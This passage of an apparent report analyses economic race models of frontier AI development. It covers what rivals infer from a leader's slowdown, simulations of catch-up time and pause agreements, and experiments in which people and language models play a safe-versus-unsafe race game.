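Leading developers also choose some of what their rivals see. A company can publish measurements of its own training, as OpenAI has done, or show off an internal model in the hope that rivals will give up. Khrushchev tried a similar tactic with Soviet missiles, and it made the Americans build their own faster.

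An outside evaluator might be able to confirm that the leader has slowed without revealing how far ahead the leader is. The follower would then learn of the slowdown quickly, but wouldn't learn that a small cut in its own precautions could win the race. This would work only partly, since the follower can estimate the gap from released models. The follower could also wait for the evaluator's confirmation before slowing down itself. That does no harm if the leader has already slowed, but if the leader is waiting for the same confirmation about the follower, neither will slow down.

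## What a rival can infer from a slowdown: models of discovered danger

A leader may stop because its engineers have found something that its rivals haven't seen. A follower doesn't know the reason, but it can treat the stop as evidence about its own next system. In the pacing and stopping models, every firm knows the hazard from the start, so a follower learns nothing about the danger from a stop.

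### A stop as evidence

Suppose a follower thinks there is a 20% chance that the next step up in capability is dangerous. It also thinks the leader would stop 90% of the time if the step were dangerous and 15% of the time if it were harmless, perhaps for lack of chips. In 100 such situations, the leader would stop in 18 of the 20 where the step is dangerous and in 12 of the 80 where it is harmless. Danger therefore accounts for 18 of the 30 stops, so when the follower sees the leader stop, its estimate of the danger rises from 20% to 60%.

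If leaders often stop for other reasons, say with probability 0.5, there are 40 harmless stops for every 18 dangerous ones. The follower's estimate of the chance of danger then rises only to 31%.

A follower also learns something when the leader carries on. With the first set of numbers, only 2 of the 70 leaders that carry on face a dangerous step, so the follower's estimate falls to 3%. It falls that far only because leaders facing a danger usually stop. If fierce competition meant they stopped only 30% of the time, a stop would raise the estimate to 33% and carrying on would lower it only to 17%. Developers in a fierce race therefore learn less from each other's decisions.

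### How far the danger is shared

These estimates concern the leader's system. A *shared danger* is a hazard that would also arise in rivals' systems. The ability to break into computers is probably shared, since other systems may acquire it as they become more capable, while a badly built training environment may be one company's problem. If the follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader's finding applies to its own system too, its estimate of its own danger rises from 20% to 40%, halfway to 60%.

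The leader's stop also removes a competitor, at least for a while. Suppose a safe next step is worth 4 to the follower while the leader is competing and 8 once it has stopped. A dangerous step is worth −10, and holding back is worth 0. If the follower puts the chance of danger at 0.2 before the stop, continuing is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. The table shows the value of continuing after the stop.

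| Chance that the danger is shared | Follower's estimate of its own danger | Value of continuing | Estimate if stops for other reasons are common | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.4 | 20% | 4.4 |
| 25% | 30% | 2.6 | 23% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 75% | 50% | −1.0 | 28% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 60% | −2.8 | 31% | 2.4 |

If leaders rarely stop without finding a danger, a leader's stop makes continuing more attractive to the follower when the chance that the follower shares the danger is below 44%. Between 44% and 61%, the bad news outweighs the gain from losing a competitor, but continuing is still better than holding back. Above 61%, the follower stops too. If leaders often stop for other reasons, a stop makes continuing more attractive even when the follower is certain that it shares any danger the leader found.

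The table assumes that each developer suffers only from its own accidents. If a disaster harms everyone, the follower can't protect itself by holding back while the leader continues. With a fully shared danger, continuing was worth 1.2 to the follower before the leader stopped, and holding back was worth −2. After the leader stops, continuing is worth −2.8 and holding back is worth 0. The follower's advantage from continuing therefore falls by 6 points, compared with 4 when accidents harm only the developer that causes them. This is the reverse of Tan's suicide region, where players race because they expect the other to deploy regardless of what they do themselves.

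The competitive gain may also be smaller than the table assumes. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's percentage gain from further progress never increases when a rival stops, and the firm has more profit to lose in a disaster. If the leader's decision to stop doubled the follower's possible loss to 20 as well as doubling its possible gain, the follower would stop once the chance of sharing passed 21%.

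A follower's response also depends on how far behind the leader it is. A follower six months behind has yet to take steps that the leader has already taken without disaster. The leader's stop suggests where the danger begins, and the follower can keep catching up until it reaches that point. It might take the warning seriously and still not slow for months.

### Learning from other people's experiments

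Economists have used models of *strategic experimentation* to study how firms learn from each other's gambles. In the best-known model, from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), each player divides its effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that may be good or worthless. The risky option is the same for everyone, like an unexplored oil field where several companies could drill. If it is good, successes arrive at random times. Players see each other's results, so the first success proves to all of them that the option is good. Until then, they gradually become more pessimistic.

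Each player would like the others to do the exploring. Suppose the safe option earns 1 a year. If the risky option is good, each player using it earns 2 a year and has one success every five years, on average. The players discount the future at 10% a year. By the formula of Keller and colleagues, a lone player gives up when its confidence that the risky option is good falls to 25%. Five players working as a team would continue down to about 8%, because each success would inform all five. If the five act for themselves, then in the equilibrium where all behave alike they give up at 25%, as the lone player does.

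A follower in this position might slow down to let the leader test first. Because all results are public in this setting, the follower learns nothing new when the leader stops. The players may also take turns, with one starting to explore when another stops.

Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015) reverses the model so that players learn from failures. The risky option is a technology that may break down too often, and in the simplest version one breakdown proves that it is bad. If players start out optimistic, they all use it until one of them has a breakdown, and then they all abandon it at once. The paper's example is Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 airliner after lithium-ion batteries came under suspicion of causing fires on Boeing's 787. While nothing breaks down, players grow more confident, and the presence of others encourages each to keep experimenting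 longer than it would alone.

In both models, players experiment too little because each bears the costs of its own experiments while everyone gets the information. AI developers, however, may keep their results secret, and their accidents may harm others. Suppose a risky test teaches a developer something worth 2 and has an expected accident cost of 1 to each of five developers, including the one running it. If that developer keeps the result to itself, it gains 1 by running the test, while the five together lose 3. Secrecy and shared harm therefore lead to too much experimentation instead of too little. If the first breakdown is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to learn from it, so the warning has to come from smaller incidents or from a developer that stops in time.

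### Private findings and the survivor's curse

Companies usually guard their results, so rivals have to infer them from what the companies do. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms racing for a prize that goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm starts with a private finding about how promising the research is, then pays to stay in the race. All it can see of its rival is whether the rival is still racing. Both grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, and each chooses when to quit for good.

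As long as its rival stays in the race, a firm assumes the rival's finding was good enough to keep it there. When the rival quits, the timing reveals what it had found, and the survivor's estimate drops suddenly. If the survivor was already close to quitting, it leaves immediately and regrets not leaving earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the *survivor's curse*.

In the version of the model that they solve in detail, suppose a year of research costs half the value of the prize, and each firm initially expects successes at a rate of one a year. If neither firm's findings changed that estimate and the two could see each other's findings, both would quit after 1.5 years. When the findings are private, each plans to stay for about 1.8 years, because it overestimates how good the other's findings are.

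If one firm's finding has lowered its estimate to 0.67 successes a year and it quits after 1.1 years, the other firm's response depends on its own findings.

| Survivor's own estimate, successes per year | Planned to quit after | Quits after, once its rival has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years (immediately) |
| 1.67 | 2.35 years | 1.7 years |

Both remaining developers cut their planned work by about eight months, but an observer would think only the first was responding to its rival's stop, because the second keeps going. A developer that continues after a leader stops may therefore still have learned from the stop, and may stop earlier than it otherwise would have.

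The firm that leaves first can suffer too. If its rival stays, the firm learns that the rival, now knowing both firms' findings, still thinks the race worthwhile. Moscarini and Squintani call this the *quitter's curse*. In an AI race, though, a leader can't safely conclude that the race is worthwhile because a follower carries on, since the follower may fear a disaster less.

Moscarini and Squintani mention a possible real case, the "fifth generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme ran in the 1980s and abandoned by the early 1990s. The case is weak evidence for the curse because the machines' commercial failure was public, and each team could have quit for that reason alone.

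In this model, the firms waste about three months of research because they are overconfident. If the private findings concerned a danger to everyone, two developers could each take the other's progress as a sign that nothing was wrong, and both would expose the public to that danger in the meantime.

With more than two players, exits can come in bunches, which Murto and Välimäki (2011) call *exit waves* in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*. In their model, each player has a project that may be good or bad, and good projects are more common when conditions are good. Players with good projects eventually have a success, which only they can see, and then never exit. Players who haven't had a success become more pessimistic and watch who exits.

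Most of the time, few players leave. When one does, the others become more pessimistic and want to quit too. But if they all quit at once, their exits would reveal so much that any one of them would do better to wait a moment and learn from the others. So each leaves with some probability. If more go, the remaining players stay pessimistic and the process repeats. If a moment passes with no exits, confidence recovers and the wave ends. The same first exit can therefore lead to a collapse or to nothing, depending on chance. If a leader stops and nobody promptly joins it, its rivals may become more confident that the problem was specific to the leader.

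How strongly one player's exit warns the others depends on how much their projects have in common. Suppose that half of the players with good projects have already had a success. If the projects are either all good or all bad, a player is at least twice as likely to quit when they are bad. If 60% are good in good conditions and 40% in bad ones, a player may be only 1.14 times as likely to quit in bad conditions, and the others then learn almost nothing from a single exit. These players don't compete with each other, so an exit is only bad news for those who remain. In an AI race, the remaining developers would also gain from losing a competitor, which would work against a wave of exits.

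Murto and Välimäki also find that with many players, few quit too early when conditions are good, but players learn too late when conditions are bad. Seeing others stay in the game encourages them to stay too. In the model, players who quit late lose only their own money. If the danger were shared, the delay would occur when the danger was real and would expose everyone to it.

### Firms that hide dead ends

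A leader can also stop without letting anyone notice. In Akcigit and Liu's model (*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, 2016), two firms start on a risky line of research that may be a dead end, and each can switch to a safer, less valuable line. A firm that discovers the dead end switches without saying so, because its rival will then keep wasting time on the risky line and leave the firm to work on the safer one alone. Drug companies often repeat each other's failures in this way, trying compounds that others have already abandoned as toxic or ineffective.

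Silence can also cause a loss by leading a firm to abandon a good line of research. A firm that has found nothing and seen no patent from its rival may suspect that the rival has quietly switched to another line, and so give up too. Akcigit and Liu find that only the weaker firm does this. An AI developer trailing the leader could similarly interpret a long gap in the leader's releases as a sign of a hidden dead end.

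If the safer line has any value, the firm strictly prefers to hide the danger from its rival. Otherwise, it gains nothing by misleading the rival.

A danger to everyone changes this calculation. Suppose the leader finds that a training method is dangerous and moves to a safer one worth 10. If it warns the follower, the follower moves too and the leader gets 5. If it stays silent and the follower's mistakes harm only the follower, the leader gets 10. But if a disaster caused by the follower would leave the leader with −90, silence is worth 10 − 100d on average, where d is the chance of that disaster, so the leader does better to warn the follower when d is above 5%. A leader that considers the danger shared and severe therefore has a selfish reason to publish, which a drug company with a failed compound lacks. The leader loses that reason if it thinks the follower would cause only a small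 accident, or is too far behind to cause any.

Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect regular payments from both firms and use them to reward whichever firm reports a dead end. Such a fund might suit lesser hazards, which firms wouldn't disclose out of self-interest alone. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021) find in *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* that competing researchers who share results can experiment more and do better overall. But more experimentation isn't clearly an improvement when each experiment puts outsiders at risk.

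### Why a follower might believe the leader

The leader may want its rivals to slow whether or not it has found a danger, so a warning alone is weak evidence. If the leader would issue the same warning in either case, the follower's estimate of the chance that it has found a danger stays at 20%. A stop is stronger evidence because it costs the leader money. Economists call an action a *costly signal* when it is too expensive to take merely to convince others.

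Suppose a leader that has found no danger would gain 10 from a rival's matching slowdown, a bluff works half the time, and the leader loses 3 for each month it pauses. The bluff gains 5 on average, so the leader loses by bluffing if the pause has to last longer than about seven weeks. A three-month pause is then good evidence that the leader has some other reason to stop. A pause is much weaker evidence if the leader loses little by it, because its machines needed maintenance or its product wasn't ready.

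Moscarini and Squintani assume that a firm quits publicly and for good, dismissing its teams and closing its facilities. They doubt that competitors would notice a temporary suspension. Because AI slowdowns are usually temporary, the leader gives up less than a firm that exits in these models, so rivals should infer less from a slowdown unless the leader lets outsiders confirm it.

Even a stop that is plainly expensive shows only that the leader had a strong reason. The follower has to consider what else the reason might be, and the alternatives call for different responses:

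- If the leader is short of money, its stop says nothing about danger. It is a good time to hire its staff and win over its customers.
- If its training run has failed technically, the method may be a dead end. The follower should avoid it, but has no safety reason to slow.
- If its system has become alarmingly capable, the danger may be real and shared, but the follower has also learned that such a system can be built.

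The last case is the most awkward, because the same discovery shows that the next system could be both dangerous and more valuable. In the earlier table, a follower that is certain the danger is shared stops, since continuing is worth −2.8. If it also learns that a safe version of the next system would be worth 16 instead of 8, continuing is worth 0.4 × 16 − 0.6 × 10 = 0.4, so it continues even though it still thinks there is a 60% chance of danger. The hacking ability that led OpenAI to pause work in 2026 was this kind of discovery, since hacking is useful to both defenders and armed forces.

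A published incident report helps the follower decide between these explanations, and a detailed enough report lets it check whether the danger applies to its own system. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is shared, so it puts its own risk at 40% and would only just choose to continue. It then runs the leader's test on its own system. The test detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. If the test finds something, the follower raises its risk estimate to 86% and stops. If not, it lowers the estimate to 7% and continues. Testing cuts the chance that it takes a dangerous step from 40% to 4% and raises its expected payoff from 0.8 to about 3.9, so it has good reason to run the test.

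A report showing that the follower's system does not share the danger will also lead the follower to speed up, which the leader may not want if it hopes rivals will slow down too. The report can contain useful technical detail as well. Rivals who read how a system broke out of its test environment learn what to guard against, but they may also get ideas for building a more capable one. A leader can limit this by publishing the test and the evidence of harm but withholding the training method. Rivals would then have to take more of the account on trust, unless an outside evaluator had seen the withheld material.

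## Simulations fitted to AI development: how fast a follower closes the gap

The race models covered so far mostly use invented numbers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to use figures in months and percentages that could describe the AI industry. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country that slows down while a follower keeps going. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is about why companies within one country race as hard as they do.

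Both papers simulate a "takeoff", which starts when AI can do all the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. A developer uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months and AI speeds up its own development, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months. The chance of disaster at full speed is 75%, and most of the danger falls in those last three months. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, which is why delay can help.

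### Calendar lag and catch-up time

The follower in the simulation has a *calendar lag* of six months, meaning that the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago. Its catch-up time is twelve months, because it gets much of its progress by learning from the leader, which Gan calls *diffusion*. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower approaches a halted leader.

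A simplified version with steady research speeds shows the effect. It measures the gap in months of the follower's normal progress and assumes that a fifth of that progress comes from the follower's own research and the rest from the leader.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's pace, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
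| 9 | 0.8 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes half the gap in less than four months, but takes more than eight to close the other half. A leader that extrapolated from the first few months would expect to be overtaken much too soon, and might end its slowdown earlier than necessary.

In Gan's formula, catch-up time is the calendar lag times (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. In the table, u is 4, so the multiplier is about 2. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, the multiplier would be 1.

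A leader that slows down instead of stopping never loses first place if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which here is a fifth of normal speed. At half speed, its lead would settle at 2.25 months of progress. If it then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of twelve. The four-month slowdown in the opening example cut A's lead from six months to four. In this model, it would leave A with a lead of just under four and a half months.

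In this simulation the follower always runs at full speed, whatever the leader does. If it could find the resources to raise its research speed by half during the halt, it would catch up in a little under ten months in the simplified version. Diffusion limits what a follower gains by speeding up, because most of its progress depends on the leader.

### Where the diffusion figure comes from

Nobody measured how much the follower learns from the leader, so Gan inferred it from two estimates in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). That report put the American lead over China at four to eight months and judged that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Using a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, Gan calculated that diffusion from the leader would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. With steady research speeds,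 the share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

Taken literally, the fitted numbers also imply that the follower's own research achieves as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would. That seems low for a country with several strong AI developers. If the follower can do more by itself, the leader has less than a year.

Some indirect evidence suggests that followers catch up fastest where they are furthest behind. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that developers improved more in the categories where they trailed their competitors. They used data from LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of AI answers, and OpenRouter, which offers access to many companies' models. Diffusion from leaders to followers would produce this pattern, but so would extra effort by developers in their weak categories.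 Only the diffusion effect would fade if the leader halted.

### When a six-month lag gives less than six months

Two followers that are both six months behind can take very different amounts of time to catch up. The table shows Gan's catch-up times for followers that depend on the leader to different degrees. The last two columns apply if both sides pause and the follower then secretly restarts.

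| Share of follower's progress learned from the leader | Catch-up time at the start | After a 12-month joint pause | After a 24-month joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| None, with half the leader's computing power | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The follower in the bottom row needs less than six months to catch up because it has more computing power now than the leader had at the same stage. Catch-up time also falls during a joint pause, because both sides keep adding chips while their capabilities stay the same. A leader can therefore halt for longer than the calendar lag if its rival mostly copies, but for less time if the rival is well equipped and independent. An American company probably has less time against another American company than against a Chinese one with the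 same lag, though Gan doesn't simulate that comparison.

### Disaster risk with and without an agreement

If the follower never slows, the leader can pause for up to twelve months and still finish first. If the leader moves its capability research budget into safety research during the pause, the chance of a disaster anywhere falls from 80% to 29%. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, the chance falls only to 71%, and the leader loses its lead.

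A twelve-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 27%, hardly better than the leader achieves alone. An agreement helps because it allows a longer pause. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a three-year pause lowers it to 2.3%.

These figures assume that when one country completes the takeoff, the other's AI stops being dangerous, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone. The results are far worse if the second country carries on and its AI remains dangerous until it finishes too.

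| Scenario | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A leader's slowdown on its own therefore helps greatly or hardly at all, depending on an assumption that Gan says the model can't justify.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. AI Futures Project prefers limits on risk that slow development late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk cuts the leader's own chance of causing a disaster from 75% to 65%, but raises the total chance of disaster from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing. The follower draws close just as both countries' systems become most dangerous. Holding capability research at 5% of computing power and safety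 at 25% from the start lowers the total to 41%.

An agreement to pause also holds only if neither country gains by cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it secretly advances without being stopped in time. Monitoring has to catch about 32% of secret advances in time for the other side to respond, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5, the same as from pausing. Catching that share takes more inspection as catch-up time shrinks, and each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which is what it gains when both pause instead of racing. The required spending exceeds 1.5 once catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

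If the follower also agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, the agreement can last until month 25.5. The follower's catch-up time stays the same because this research adds nothing to its capability. But the chance of disaster with a three-year pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, and a safer pause is worth more to both countries, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring easier to pay for.

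Safety knowledge can also reduce risk without an agreement. If both countries run to completion and only the leader pauses, the risk falls from 94% to 47% when the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Stafford and colleagues warned that safer technology might tempt a follower to gamble, but the follower in Gan's simulation can't respond that way because it is already at full speed.

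The dates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. They are based on milder risks than the takeoff simulation's, with a 40% chance of disaster if both countries race instead of 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible for the first six months, and the agreement is stable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a lasting strategic loss, but in the simulation a leader that waits out the full three years while its rival cheats still finishes first.

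### Three sources of pressure to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the same takeoff to three equal companies. Three companies acting as one would accept another month of delay only if it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company racing the other two would require a reduction of about 8.3 points, which the paper divides into three parts.

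| Source of pressure | Size, in percentage points of hazard per month |
|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.25 |
| Harm that falls on others | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |

Impatience is the discount rate, here 3% a year. Each company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the rest of the harm falls on others. A delay must therefore cut the hazard by 0.75 points before one company finds it worthwhile, three times the cut needed if the company counted all the harm. The contest part reflects the better odds of commercial leadership from arriving early. A company with a year's head start on two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, against 33% if all three are level.

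The paper then removes these pressures to see how fast the companies would go.

| Companies' situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Racing under all three pressures | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 0.06% | 6% |

Ending the contest removes 91% of the excess risk if it is done first, but only the remaining 39% if each company already counts all the harm it causes. The pressures multiply each other, so neither percentage is the contest's true share. Their average is 65%.

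The paper also infers the strength of the contest from an assumption that companies spend half their computing power on capability research. It sets the contest to whatever strength would make them spend that much, so any other motive for hurrying, such as an executive's belief that his company is the most careful, would be counted as part of the contest.

If the contest is the main pressure, a follower should care a lot about position and only a little about the leader's good example. This fits the earlier result that when one company nearly stops, its two rivals slow down only partly. Ending the contest might take unusual openness. If all companies published every capability finding at once, nobody could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. The paper leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

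### The White House Accord

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, so the paper predicts that it won't slow the race. If the audits led every company to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. Companies would offset part of that gain by going faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

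This prediction follows almost directly from the model's assumption that each company picks one pace for the whole takeoff, so none can slow on condition that the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other, outside evaluators might make mutual restraint easier by revealing a hidden race. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may not help them in this way.

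### Measured and assumed inputs

Almost none of the inputs are measurements. The six-month lag comes closest to being one, since Epoch AI found a similar gap between Chinese and American systems when it compared released models. The year-long catch-up time, the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the reduction to 40% under strict regulation are AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose the computing growth rate, the follower's weaker safety research and the value of strategic control to each country.

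Some results change little when the inputs change. Doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months delays the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but it raises the risk remaining after a three-year joint pause from 2.3% to 10%.

Other results depend heavily on the inputs. If racing carries a 25% chance of disaster, the contest's average share of the excess risk falls from 65% to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, impatience and uncounted harm are enough to produce the race without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies choose the assumed 50%. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts of the takeoff's length range from 9 to 18 months, so one that short is quite possible.

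None of the slowdowns is worthwhile unless safety research is productive. If developers learned nothing from it, a slower takeoff would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even companies under a common rule would go as fast as they could. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds that a regulator can't guarantee limits on both risk and delay without knowing the minimum that safety research will achieve.

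## Experiments with human players and with language models

Gan's simulated follower runs at full speed whatever the leader does, so the simulation can't show what a follower would choose. Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 gave people and language models that choice, using a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied mathematically in *To regulate or not*. Two developers race through many rounds towards a large prize. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but if it is unsafe throughout, it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. The model is evolutionary, so players copy the strategies that earn the most instead of working out a best response. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. If the prize is large and close, two unsafe developers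 do better than two safe ones when p is below 1 − 1/s, because they reach the same prize sooner. But unsafe play spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets. With s at 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if all played safe.

### People racing in pairs

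In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 paid adults played a version of this game online, each as a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice and position. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, so a company that switched from Unsafe to Safe slowed by a third. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round than Safe, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

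Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, and if it did, it lost everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate lottery task, would predict who chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their lottery choices barely predicted how they raced. Most race models predict more caution as the danger grows, but these players hardly reacted to the higher risk.

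The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

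They then looked at what had happened earlier in each race. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. The table converts their estimates into probabilities, assuming that a player level with its rival chooses Unsafe half the time after both chose Safe in the previous round. A company gains a one-step lead by choosing Unsafe for two rounds while its rival chooses Safe.

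| What happened in the last round | Chance of Unsafe, one step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| The player chose Safe, its rival Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| The player chose Unsafe, its rival Safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

The rival's last move made the biggest difference. A follower one step behind was 9 to 24 percentage points less likely to choose Unsafe if the leader had just chosen Safe than if the leader had just chosen Unsafe. Followers therefore seem to have partly matched leaders. Leaders were also much more likely to give up a slowdown if the follower didn't match it. After choosing Safe, a leader chose Unsafe next 43% of the time if the follower had also chosen Safe, and 63% of the time if the follower had chosen Unsafe.

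Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. Being behind made players significantly more likely to choose Unsafe only after a round in which both had chosen Safe, and that result was barely under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out what each player had done in the first round. Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, followers were estimated to be slightly less likely than leaders to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the models in which a follower close behind gambles to catch up.

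The apparent matching is also uncertain. The two players in a race keep reacting to each other, so a player whose rival has just chosen Unsafe may have provoked that choice. In another analysis by the researchers that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the 65% in the table for a level player would fall to about 57%, and its difference from 50% would narrowly miss significance (p = 0.057). Measuring how followers respond to a slowdown would require making randomly chosen leaders slow down and comparing their rivals' behaviour with that of other followers, but in this experiment every leader decided for itself.

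The matching result agrees with many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy the other player's last move. It is therefore the finding most likely to hold outside this game. However, each player here learned of a rival's change of pace within one round, while an AI company may not find out for months.

The rule that only winners can suffer a setback is a larger difference from the real race, because it protects the company that finishes second. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a company faces a rival that always chooses Unsafe. If the company starts with Safe and then copies its rival, it stays half a step behind and can expect about 17 points, compared with 12 for the winner. If it also chose Unsafe from the start, it would tie and could expect only 7. But if the winner's setback ruined both companies, the 17 points would fall to less than 2.

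In Han and colleagues' model, sharing the damage from a disaster changed almost nothing when the prize was close. When the prize was far off, sharing made unsafe play more common, because safe developers no longer escaped the consequences of their rivals' choices. By that reasoning, the experiment may understate how much people would race under a shared danger. But people might take more care if their choices could hurt somebody else, which the experiment didn't test.

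The stakes were also tiny. Choosing Unsafe earned a player less than three extra pence per round, and even a disaster cost only a couple of pounds. Company directors risk billions of dollars and their own careers, but they have months to decide, plenty of advice and ways to talk to their rivals. The players couldn't announce or explain a slowdown, so the experiment can't show whether a follower would believe a leader that did.

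### Language models as companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe at each maximum risk, next to the human results and the prediction of an evolutionary model of the experiment.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
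|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The evolutionary model predicts almost universal racing at 60% and almost none at 90%, but neither the people nor these five language models behaved that way. The model fit people's choices only when the researchers assumed that players copy successful strategies very loosely and often switch at random.

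Claude Opus 5 had the most extreme policy, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two of the Gemini models always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk, while GPT-5 nano rarely chose it at any risk. GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human average, but its races didn't resemble the human races much. The researchers sorted all the races by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5 nano's play fell into three cautious ones.

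The models also differed in how much they reacted to a rival. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, 7% for GPT-5.4 nano and 4% for GPT-5 nano. The figure for GPT-5 nano is less informative because its choices varied so little that there was hardly anything to predict. Still, a leader that slowed in this game could expect some of the models to respond and others to carry on much as before.

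Instructions had an even larger effect. In another test, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt about how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing that sentence from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured, had made almost no difference. Anyone who uses language models to simulate a rival company's board is therefore likely to get the behaviour that the prompt describes. A model's choices in the game are also not evidence about the managers of the company that built it.

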